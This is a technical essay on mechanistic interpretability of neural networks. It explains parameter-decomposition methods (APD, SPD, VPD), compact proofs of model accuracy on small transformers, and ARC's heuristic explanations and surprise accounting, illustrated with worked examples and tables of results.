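For example, a network might use small changes to many weights across several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. Those changes together would form one component. Removing it should affect the output only when the network uses that fact.

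If a layer just multiplies its input by a matrix, a transcoder can keep getting sparser by adding narrower and narrower entries to its dictionary. Braun and colleagues argue that components can't be added in this way, because they must sum to the weights and the extra ones would stop the total from matching.

The measure of simplicity comes from linear algebra. The simplest non-zero matrix has *rank one*. It measures how far its input points in a single direction and writes an output along a single direction, in proportion to that measurement. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number of them that suffices. The description length of an input's active components is then

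(number of active components) × log₂ C + α × (total rank of the active components),

where C is the number of components available and α is a number of bits per rank.

This formula determines when two parts should count as one component. Suppose C is 1,024, so that naming a component takes 10 bits, and α is 8. Two separate rank-one components take 18 bits each, or 36 if the network needs both. Merged into one component, they take 26 bits whenever the network needs either. Merging therefore saves bits if the network needs both on more than four ninths of the inputs that need at least one. The result depends on the choice of α. If α is zero, everything merges into a single component, which is the original network, and if α is very large, every component has rank one.

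Neither the number of active components nor the rank changes smoothly, so APD has to approximate both. For each input, it estimates how much each component affects the output using gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. It then runs the network with only the most influential components and adjusts them so the output matches the original network's. A further penalty pushes down the components' rank.

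Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they knew, or had good reason to believe, what the right components were. One network compressed 40 features into 10 dimensions and then recovered them. APD found a component for each feature, and the components' directions closely matched the true ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 is exact. The components were somewhat too small, at 94% of the correct size. A second network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 units, so the functions had to share units. APD again found a component for each function. Removing a random half of the components changed the output only slightly, as long as the components for the current input were kept. But some components also partly computed a second function, and this was more common when the 50 units were spread over two layers.

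These are good results, since the components could have turned out to be wrong. But APD was too computationally demanding for realistic networks, because each component can be as large as the whole network. It also needed careful tuning, and the researcher had to choose in advance how many components could be active.

### Testing parts by removing them

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a successor, SPD, that needs less computation. SPD splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one *subcomponents*. A matrix that connects 768 activations to 3,072 units contains about 2.4 million numbers, but 3,840 are enough to specify a rank-one subcomponent of it. However, SPD splits a mechanism that spans several layers, or has a higher rank, into several subcomponents, which somebody then has to group.

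SPD also replaces the gradient estimate with a more direct test. A second network uses the original network's activations to predict the *causal importance* of every subcomponent, a number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 0 should be removable without changing the output, while one with importance 1 should stay as it is. During training, SPD shrinks each subcomponent by a random amount, but never below the fraction set by its importance. At importance 0.7, for example, between 70% and 100% of it remains. If the output changes, the predicted importance was too low. A penalty on high values keeps the second network from assigning high importance to everything, and researchers don't have to fix the number of active parts beforehand.

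In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, presented adversarial Parameter Decomposition, or VPD, and applied it to a whole language model. The method has four requirements:

- The subcomponents add up to the original weights. An extra piece for each matrix holds any remaining difference, and training keeps this piece small.
- Each input needs as few subcomponents as possible.
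- For a given input, removing any combination of the unneeded subcomponents, wholly or partly, leaves the output nearly the same.
- Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

The phrase "any combination" rules out a way of cheating. Suppose we make up one component for each input in the data that gives the right output for that input by itself. We then add one last component that makes the total equal the original weights. Each input now needs only one component, and its output is still correct if we remove all the others together. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this is a giant lookup table, which we could construct without looking inside the network. It fails if we leave in some of the other inputs' components, because they interfere with the output.

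The same condition identifies subcomponents that cancel each other out. If one subcomponent raises a number on some input and another lowers it by the same amount, removing both leaves the number unchanged, but removing only one changes it. The network therefore uses both on that input, and a description that omits them is incomplete.

There are too many combinations to try them all. SPD samples them at random, which mostly measures the average effect and can miss a rare combination with a large effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without further safeguards, a deliberate search could find removals that made the language model's predictions worse than random guessing. VPD therefore includes such a search in training, which is why its name includes "adversarial". An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the removals to increase the error, and the training procedure adjusts the subcomponents and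 their predicted importances to reduce it.

An unlimited search would be too strict. In a network with superposition, each inactive mechanism adds a little noise, which mostly cancels out. A search could remove only the mechanisms whose noise is negative, which would change the output even if the decomposition is good. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate a decomposition by applying the same removals to a whole batch of texts, because removals that do damage across many texts are more likely to reveal a real flaw. They admit that they don't have a fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

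To keep subcomponents simple, VPD makes each one rank one and penalizes frequent use. A subcomponent needed by half of all inputs adds slightly more to the penalty than two subcomponents each needed by a quarter, which encourages the method to separate unrelated mechanisms. The penalty was chosen largely by trial and error, but the VPD paper also gives a reason based on description length. Rounding a subcomponent's numbers causes errors on every input that needs it, so subcomponents needed by more inputs have to be stored with more bits of precision.

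### Results on a language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million are in the 24 matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents and used 9,972. On average, about 2% of these, or 205, are needed at each token. Specifying which 205 takes at most about 2,700 bits.

The description is shorter only per token. The full set of 9,972 subcomponents contains somewhere between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the matrices it came from. The network that predicts which subcomponents matter has about 540 million weights, going by the dimensions in the paper. A reader who is given the list of subcomponents for a text doesn't need this network, but producing a list for a new text requires it or another method.

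To assess how much of the model's ability the short list preserves, the paper measures prediction error with cross-entropy, where lower is better. It also reports how far into training the original model had reached the same error.

| Version of the model | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
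| Unneeded ones removed completely | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The original model had already reached 2.94 after about an eighth of its training, so the increase from 2.71 means that the short description loses much of what the model learned later. When a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries replaced a single layer of the much larger GPT-4, the resulting performance was equivalent to 10% of GPT-4's training. Bushnaq and colleagues think their result compares favourably, since they replaced all the layers, but note that the two models may not be comparable.

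The requirement about combinations is only partly met. The paper runs a search to choose which supposedly unneeded subcomponents to remove, then uses KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes, to measure how far the model's predicted probabilities move. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, so removing some combinations of these subcomponents completely changes the output.

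Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing the non-attention parts of all four layers (attention moves information between a transformer's tokens). With the usual training for each method, VPD lost less accuracy for the same number of active parts, and this held for three ways of counting them. The advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the model's final output. In the setting they were trained for, the best of these transcoders raised the prediction error by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

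However, those transcoders did well only when given the original model's activations, which they had been trained on. When each instead received the slightly wrong outputs of the ones before it, the error rose by 2.9 to 3.5, while VPD's result stayed about the same. The accuracy of a faithful copy of each layer shouldn't depend on which of these inputs it receives, so the transcoders had apparently learned to fit both the layers and the test conditions. Accuracy at a given length was therefore a poor guide to which method had described the model's workings.

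VPD also avoided feature splitting. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents when given anywhere from half to four times as much capacity, while the transcoders used nearly all the capacity they had. But repeated runs with different random starting points didn't produce closely matching subcomponents. The average similarity between the closest matches was about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions, compared with 0.81 for transcoders with their usual training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many different decompositions might be equally faithful. If so, finding a short description of this kind doesn't show that it is the only correct one.

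### Six parts or 150

The clearest example of a description that is too short comes from the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts "her" when all the others are removed, and found six. Some of them pass on to the next word the information that "princess" is female, and the rest respond to the verb "lost" and make an object pronoun more likely.

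The six subcomponents give "her" a probability of 0.895, which is higher than the full model's. They also work for "The lady lost her crown." But the probability fell below 0.0005 when a search chose which of the other subcomponents to keep. The model has other pathways that favour other words, and the six subcomponents don't suppress them. Requiring robustness to such a search produced a set of 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443. Even this set isn't complete, and the paper doesn't try to explain all of it.

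The six parts in the shorter description are enough to produce "her" in isolation, but the 150-part description is closer to what happens in the model. If we judged explanations only by their length and whether they gave the right word, we would choose the six-part description.

### Editing the model by hand

Someone who knows what part of a model does should be able to change it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with a subcomponent that is active at the start of text emoticons such as ":)". They kept the direction it reads from and changed the direction it writes to, aiming to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The edit raised the probability of "o" in the right places, with some side effects elsewhere.

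They compared it with LoRA, a standard way to adjust a model by training a small low-rank addition to its weights. LoRA with 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. With only 10 examples, it had fewer near the emoticons but more elsewhere. They also say they picked a favourable task, because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents just for emoticons. The experiment shows that the description of this subcomponent was accurate enough to guide an edit, but not that editing by hand is better than training or that it would work for behaviours spread over many parts.

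It is also unclear how well the approach works for larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a different method, reports that VPD's decompositions of larger models are uninterpretable and give poor edits. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) avoids some of the work by looking only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data. The result doesn't describe the whole model, but it may be enough for someone with a specific question.

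### A short list of parameters and a short computation

Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the network's computation, including the nonlinear steps, such as the ReLU, through which the parts affect each other. Their method, VPD, instead shortens the list of parameters that the network uses on each input, which they call "merely a proxy measure".

Layers with the same number of subcomponents can compute functions of very different complexity. For example, a layer of 3,072 ReLU units might read from one direction and write to one direction. Its input and output weight matrices each have rank one, so two subcomponents describe them. With suitable weights and biases, the layer's output is a straight line. With others, each unit starts to respond at a different point, and the output is a curve with up to 3,072 bends. That curve may take thousands of numbers to describe, even though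 the layer has two subcomponents in both cases.

The paper's diagrams have a similar gap. They show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular text, such as the sentence about the princess, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram without running the model. Early tests suggest that the subcomponents interact in simpler ways than they might have, though the paper calls this evidence far from definitive. It also describes the lack of a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is as an open problem.

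## Shorter proofs as evidence of understanding

We can measure how complicated a network's computation is, without first defining its parts, by how much work it takes to prove that the network gets its answers right. Running the network on every possible input settles this without any understanding of how the network works, but it takes a lot of arithmetic. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that somebody who understands the network should be able to prove a good lower bound on its accuracy with much less work.

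Each proof by Gross and colleagues combines a mathematical argument with a calculation. The argument establishes that a checking program never outputs more than the true accuracy, whatever the network's weights are. The calculation is a record of running that program on one particular network, which gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The argument is short compared with the record, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record, and by how fast that number grows with the size of the network and its inputs. They measure tightness by dividing the lower bound by the true accuracy. Tightness ranges from 0, for an empty proof that guarantees only 0% accuracy, to 1, for a proof that checks every input and so gives the exact accuracy.

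### A network that picks the largest number

The test case is *max-of-k*, the task of returning the largest of k whole numbers. In the main experiments, k is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers from different random starting points. Each has one layer and one attention head, with no ReLU units and 8,320 weights. On average, they get 99.92% of the inputs right.

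The networks all work in much the same way. Each of the four numbers gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller would. Most of the attention therefore goes to the largest number, and the network copies what it attends to into its answer. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but these are rarely the largest of four. The order of the numbers and the last number's direct effect on the answer hardly matter.

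### From every input to a few million operations

The *brute-force proof* runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 140 trillion operations.

The *cubic proof* uses the fact that the network mixes the contributions of the four numbers in proportion to their attention shares. Suppose the input is 17, 5, 40, 23. The proof considers simpler sequences that keep the 40 and the final 23 and fill the other places with copies of one smaller number from the input or with more 40s, such as 17, 17, 40, 23 and 5, 5, 40, 23. If the network outputs 40 on all of these, it must also output 40 on the original, because a mixture of distracting numbers can't interfere more than the worst of them alone. The proof also assumes the least favourable order, since order hardly affects the network's output. This leaves fewer than 200,000 cases. The proof is called cubic because the number of cases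 grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

The *sub-cubic proofs* avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Attention falls off steeply for smaller numbers, so the proofs group together all numbers far enough below the largest and assume the worst case for that group. They count the network as wrong on any input where another number is too close to the largest, which is about 6.9% of inputs for the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely. Finding this cutoff can take longer than the brute-force proof, but the search doesn't add to the proof's length, which includes only the work of checking the answer.

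Minimizing two quantities separately can give a lower bound on their sum that is looser than necessary. For example, if y lies between 0 and 10, the sum of y and −y is always 0, but their separate minimums add up to −10, because the first occurs at y = 0 and the second at y = 10. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average of one quantity into the other before taking the minimums. This works well when the averaged quantity varies little around its average, and knowing how the network works helps to identify such quantities.

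Some sub-cubic proofs also simplify the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the network can attend to. The table is almost a rank-one matrix, since a number's score depends mostly on its size and very little on the last number. These proofs calculate the rank-one part exactly and bound the rest.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: the brute-force proof, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to powers of two.

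| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Rank-one attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Rank-one attention with a cheaper error limit | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

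The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The advantage grows with longer inputs. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. Random testing gives an estimate of about 99.5% for the true accuracy, but does not prove it.

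### What length and tightness indicate

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting its *unexplained dimensions*, the free numbers needed to describe the network's behaviour once we accept the proof's assumptions about its structure. A brute-force proof makes no such assumptions, so it leaves a complete lookup table with 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. Across the proof strategies, shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, and they conclude that shorter proofs seem to need more mechanistic understanding.

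This correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem. A proof has to calculate whatever it doesn't explain, so a proof with fewer unexplained dimensions will usually be shorter almost by definition. The measure also isn't a description length, since the cubic proof leaves about 16,000 dimensions unexplained, nearly twice the number of weights in the network. Stronger evidence is that Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, which is also a part of the network they don't fully understand.

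Their other main finding is that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. To test this, they compared proofs of the same length that treat the attention table as rank one. The closer a network's table was to rank one, the tighter the bound. In the strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. The comparison covers only one part of the explanation, but proof length can't explain the difference in tightness.

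Across all the strategies together, however, the proofs that use more understanding have *worse* bounds. Gross and colleagues' explanation is that unless a network can be compressed without loss, a shorter account will lose more, however good it is. We therefore can't rank two explanations by length alone. One proof is clearly better than another only if it improves on either length or tightness without being worse on the other.

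This standard can settle some disputes between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies it to rival accounts of networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as permutations. The paper converts each account into a proof and finds that its own account, which is more complete, gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to score the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations.

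### Small errors with large worst cases

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is that small errors add up in the worst case. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically around 10, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a sum of 100.

In the max-of-4 networks, the attention table is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the simple patterns from each matrix, leaving four matrices that look like noise. For the network they studied most closely, the product of these remainders changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. This is harmless because raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7 on the same scale. But finding the 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid.

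| How the limit on the error is found | Limit |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 |
| Use the largest singular value of each matrix separately | 43 |
| Track the largest differences within rows, matrix by matrix | 97 |
| Use the overall size (Frobenius norm) of each matrix separately | 2,732 |

A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any input. An error of 2,732 would outweigh the difference between 0 and 63 several times over, so a proof that must allow for it guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short, human-readable explanation exists for why such errors don't build up.

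### A layer that approximates an integral

The max-of-k networks have no ReLU units, and networks with these units are harder to summarise. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer of 512 ReLU units, known as a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), in a network that adds two numbers modulo 59, returning the remainder after dividing their sum by 59. Nanda and colleagues (2023) and Zhong and colleagues (2023) had described the layer's inputs and outputs in similar networks, but to describe the layer itself they had evaluated it on every input. Yip and colleagues do not consider this an explanation of how the layer works.

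The network represents a number a as a point on a circle at the angle ka, for a few values of k called frequencies. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point in the direction k(a + b)/2, or directly opposite. The layer then has to double this angle. Each unit has its own angle φ, which determines when it responds. Yip and colleagues found that a unit's effect on the output is a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. They also found that the angles of the units are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over the units approximates an integral:

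∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each unit supplies one rectangle in the approximation, as in school exercises on the area under a curve.

This greatly reduces the computation needed for checking. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so a rectangle's width and position limit its error, whatever a, b and c are. One pass over the 512 units therefore gives an error limit for all 3,481 pairs of inputs. A second term allows for output angles that are not exactly twice the input angles.

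| Frequency | Actual error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The percentages are relative to the average size of the integral. A limit of 100% would be worthless, since predicting zero every time would do as well. The proved limits are below 100%, but they are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. Errors from rectangles that are too wide partly cancel errors from neighbouring ones that are too narrow, and Yip and colleagues don't know a quick way to calculate by how much.

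They also bounded only part of the layer. A ReLU is the sum of a linear half, x/2, and an absolute-value half, |x|/2, and the limits in the table cover only the absolute-value half. These limits also leave out the biases and the information that bypasses the layer, so they don't guarantee any level of accuracy for the whole network. The account also fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks trained in the same way, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all the relevant units.

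The integral also left out a weaker wave, at twice the main frequency, that Yip and colleagues found in most units. This wave supports the correct answer when the points for a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, where their average lies close to the centre and the main signal is weak. They noticed it because an older formula, whose signal doesn't weaken in these cases, fitted the network's output scores better than theirs, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 86%.

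### Whether proofs can work for large networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the max-of-k work, considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is "too strict" a notion. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Suppose one unit in an image network detects curves and passes the result to a later unit. To guarantee what the later unit does, we would have to prove that no other unit cancels the signal.

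Proving that something has no structure is often very hard. For example, if the decimal digits of π behave like random digits, each digit from 0 to 9 appears a tenth of the time, but ARC regarded a proof of this as out of reach. ARC therefore prefers *heuristic explanations*, which assume there is no structure until somebody points it out. For a max-of-k network, ARC's heuristic estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as hard for people to read.

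Gross and colleagues treat a loose bound as a sign of gaps in our understanding. If ARC is right, a bound can also be loose because the remaining errors cancel by chance and there is nothing more to understand about them. We can't tell from the bound alone which is the case, so it is a less useful measure of understanding.

One response is to stop requiring a proof to handle every input in detail. A post on the forum LessWrong about bounding a toy transformer's performance with the probabilistic method suggests proving high accuracy on a set of typical inputs, then using probability theory to limit how many inputs fall outside it. For example, 100 tosses of a fair coin give between 35 and 65 heads more than 99.8% of the time. A proof could use such regularities, which the network may also rely on.

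Another problem is that people have had to write a new proof for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general recipe based on a *crosscoder*, which is like a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of dictionary entries. The proof works through the network layer by layer, using the rule

error after a layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error,

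where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 everywhere, an error in the first of ten layers could be 512 times as large after the last. With current crosscoders, the recipe gives no useful bound for a whole model, though it does for a single MLP layer.

Part of the new error comes from dictionary entries that affect the same unit together. The paper adds a penalty for this overlap to the crosscoder's training. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest entry at each unit preserved about 60% of the layer's performance, compared with 10% without it. This makes a short proof easier to write, but the penalty changes the explanation and not the model.

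Other researchers use automatic verifiers, which calculate bounds that hold for every input in a continuous region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses them to find small parts of image networks that provably agree with the full network throughout such a region. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies them to language models, to bound how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the layer it describes when synonyms replace words in the input. It checks one layer at a time because the verifiers can't yet handle a full model.

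In GPT-2, the proved limits rise in later layers. So do the largest errors that Ladner and Althoff found by deliberately searching for bad inputs, so the strictness of proof can't be the only cause. Training one of GPT-2's autoencoders to take the verifier's limit into account lowered the limit by about 90% and the number of active entries by 81%, so the shorter description also had the better guarantee. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest entries for a text were certain to remain among the strongest under the changes. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

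## Counting the surprise an explanation leaves

A proof's length and the tightness of its bound have different units, so nobody can say how much tightness is worth giving up for a shorter proof. ARC's alternative to a proof is a heuristic explanation, which has a scoring method that measures both sides of this trade-off in bits.

### Assuming no structure by default

A *heuristic explanation* gives a best guess about some quantity, such as a network's accuracy, by treating everything as random except the structure that somebody has pointed out. If there are 100 errors of size 1, a proof has to allow for them adding up to 100, but a heuristic explanation treats their signs as coin tosses and estimates that the sum is near zero. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) applies this approach to the network that picks the largest number, roughly following the cubic proof but estimating the error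 terms instead of bounding them.

However, a heuristic explanation can be wrong. If all 100 errors had the same sign for a reason nobody had noticed, the guess would be off by 100. ARC calls such explanations *defeasible* because finding more structure can overturn their conclusions. Confidence in them has to come from a thorough search for structure.

ARC accepts this risk partly because some facts may have no better explanation. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that its outputs look random. If a circuit computed one, we would not expect to find a better explanation of its outputs than treating them as random.

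### Two kinds of surprise

The surprise of an event, in bits, is the ideal length of its code, −log₂ P. *Surprise accounting* measures how surprising a fact remains once we have an explanation for it, and also charges the explanation for its own coincidences:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts how many times something in the explanation worked out by chance. The second depends on how probable the explanation makes the fact. ARC compares the first term to the length of a proof and the second to the tightness of its bound. Because both terms are in bits, we can add them and use the sum to rank any two explanations of the same fact. Gross and colleagues could not rank their proofs this way. The sum resembles a two-part code, with the explanation as the rule and the remaining surprise as the corrections.

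### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has eight inputs. The top and bottom halves each pass all eight through four gates, then two, then one, and a final gate combines the two results. The mix of AND and OR gates looks random, as does the placement of NOT gates on some of the connections. Yet the circuit seems to output TRUE whatever the inputs are.

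| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Chance of TRUE on each input | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 78.125% | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 |

There are 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, we can predict each output no better than a coin toss, so each TRUE carries 1 bit of surprise.

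The final gate could equally well have been an AND, so it takes 1 bit to specify that it is an OR. Given random inputs, an OR gate outputs TRUE three times out of four. Each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, of surprise, which comes to 106.25 bits for all 256. This single observation removes more than half of the surprise, although it doesn't prove that the output is TRUE on any particular input.

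To compare the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit, we can pair each gate input in the top half with the one in the same position in the bottom half. This gives 15 pairs, counting the two inputs of the final gate as one. Exactly one side has a NOT gate in the eight pairs where the circuit's own inputs come in, while in the other seven, either both sides have one or neither does. The two sides of each pair could have matched or differed, so this pattern adds 15 bits to the 1 bit for the final gate.

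With this pattern, the two halves start from opposite values, so their correlation is −1. An AND gate in one half and an OR gate in the other would keep the values exactly opposite, while two gates of the same kind would weaken the correlation. We haven't noticed any pattern in the gates yet, so we average over the possibilities. This halves the correlation at each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The final gate's inputs are therefore both FALSE 21.875% of the time, slightly less than the 25% we would expect if they were independent. The surprise given the explanation falls by 15.08 bits, barely more than the 15 bits needed to describe the pattern.

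Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so noticing this takes another 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, the opposite of "a and b" is "not a, or not b", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE, and no surprise remains.

ARC hopes to find explanations of real networks automatically, by adjusting an explanation's free parameters to minimise total surprise. The example suggests this could be difficult, because the NOT pattern is essential to the final explanation but saves less than a tenth of a bit by itself. A search that looked only for immediate savings could easily miss it.

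### Why the count stops at 23

ARC argues that a cleverer observation would not bring the total below 23, based on how the circuit was made. Its designer chose the top half at random, used De Morgan's laws to make the bottom half the negation of the top half, and joined the two with an OR gate. A circuit of this shape involves 45 either-or choices, 15 for the types of its gates and 30 for whether each gate input has a NOT gate. The pattern leaves 22 of these choices free and determines the other 23, so only about one random circuit in 8.4 million (2²³) would have it.

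ARC generalises this into a stopping rule that compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the fact. For example, picking one candidate out of 1,024 at random is 10 bits of optimisation. If the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

ARC adds that its construction might be accidentally redundant, and in one respect it is, because the output can be TRUE on every input even if the two gates in a pair are of the same kind. For example, "a or b" and "not a, or not b" can't both be FALSE, so two OR gates just before the final one would work as well. Only one of the four possible combinations of gates in a pair can spoil the result, and which one depends on the NOT gates between that pair and the output. A check that a pair avoids this combination succeeds by chance three times out of four, so it contributes 0.415 bits instead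 of 1. Using this weaker check for all seven pairs lowers the total from 23 bits to about 18.9. The 23 bits measure the pattern that the designer put in, which is slightly more than the constant output needs.

### What minimum description length would choose

Somebody applying MDL to the circuit's 256 outputs would look for the shortest rule that reproduces them, which is "always output TRUE". The circuit "x₁ or not x₁" implements this rule. It has perfect fidelity, but it doesn't explain why the original 15-gate circuit always outputs TRUE.

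Both methods are based on information theory, but MDL is used to select a rule for some data, while surprise accounting is used to score explanations of why a given circuit behaves as it does. An explanation can lower the total only by identifying something about the circuit's own parts, so replacing the circuit with a simpler one that has the same outputs doesn't lower it. Judging explanations by length and fidelity alone, by contrast, would favour a short program even if the network worked in a different way.

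### When a lookup table is good enough

The same accounting applies to whether a lookup table validly explains the behaviour of a network that has memorised a list of facts. ARC says that an explanation based on how the network generalises is better if its total surprise is lower. If no such explanation exists, the lookup table is good enough.

Suppose a network correctly answers 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. With no explanation, this carries 1,000 bits of surprise. A lookup table that shows where the network stores each answer removes this surprise but adds 1,000 bits of its own, one for each stored answer that happens to be right. Training must have supplied about 1,000 bits too, since the answers don't follow from anything else, so by the stopping rule there is no further explanation to find.

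Lillicrap and Kording's examples of balloons and clowns are facts of roughly this kind. On ARC's view, a long list can be the best possible explanation of what a network knows about them. An explanation should then be judged by comparing its length in bits with the amount of information training put into the network, rather than by its length alone.

### The choice of reference class

We counted 1 bit for the final OR gate by assuming that it could only have been an AND or an OR, with equal probability. The *reference class* is the set of circuits from which we imagine drawing the actual one, and the choice of class is somewhat arbitrary.

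Suppose the class also allowed XOR gates, which output TRUE if exactly one input is TRUE. Noticing that the final gate is an OR, or that a gate in the bottom half is the opposite of its partner, would then each take log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The full explanation would take 27.7 bits instead of 23. Now suppose the class contained only circuits whose bottom half is either a copy of the top half or its negation. The same explanation would then take 2 bits, one to specify copy or negation and one to specify the final gate.

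The amount of optimisation also depends on the reference class. If XOR gates were available, the designer's construction would also amount to 27.7 bits of optimisation. The comparison between surprise and optimisation can therefore stay the same when the class changes, even though both numbers change. But this works only if we use the same class for both, and nobody has a principled way to choose one for a trained network. Some explanations might need to combine several classes, or use one that doesn't correspond to any precise probability distribution. Until somebody solves this problem, the bit counts remain partly informal.

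### Full understanding of a very small network

In January 2026, ARC applied these ideas to trained networks in *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. An explanation here is a *mechanistic estimate* of a network's accuracy, deduced from the weights instead of measured on examples. ARC says we fully understand a network if the total surprise of our estimate is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. Nobody can count those bits directly, but they can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

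ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are *recurrent* networks, which read the list one number at a time and use the same weights at every step to update a set of hidden units. After the last number, the network scores each position, and its answer is the position with the highest score.

| Parameters | Hidden units | Length of list | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version | Does ARC fully understand it? |
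|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden units | No |

With only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries. To explain why the network does so well, ARC looked at the difference between its two output scores. The hidden units are ReLUs without biases, so this difference has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and constant within each of six wedge-shaped regions of the input plane.

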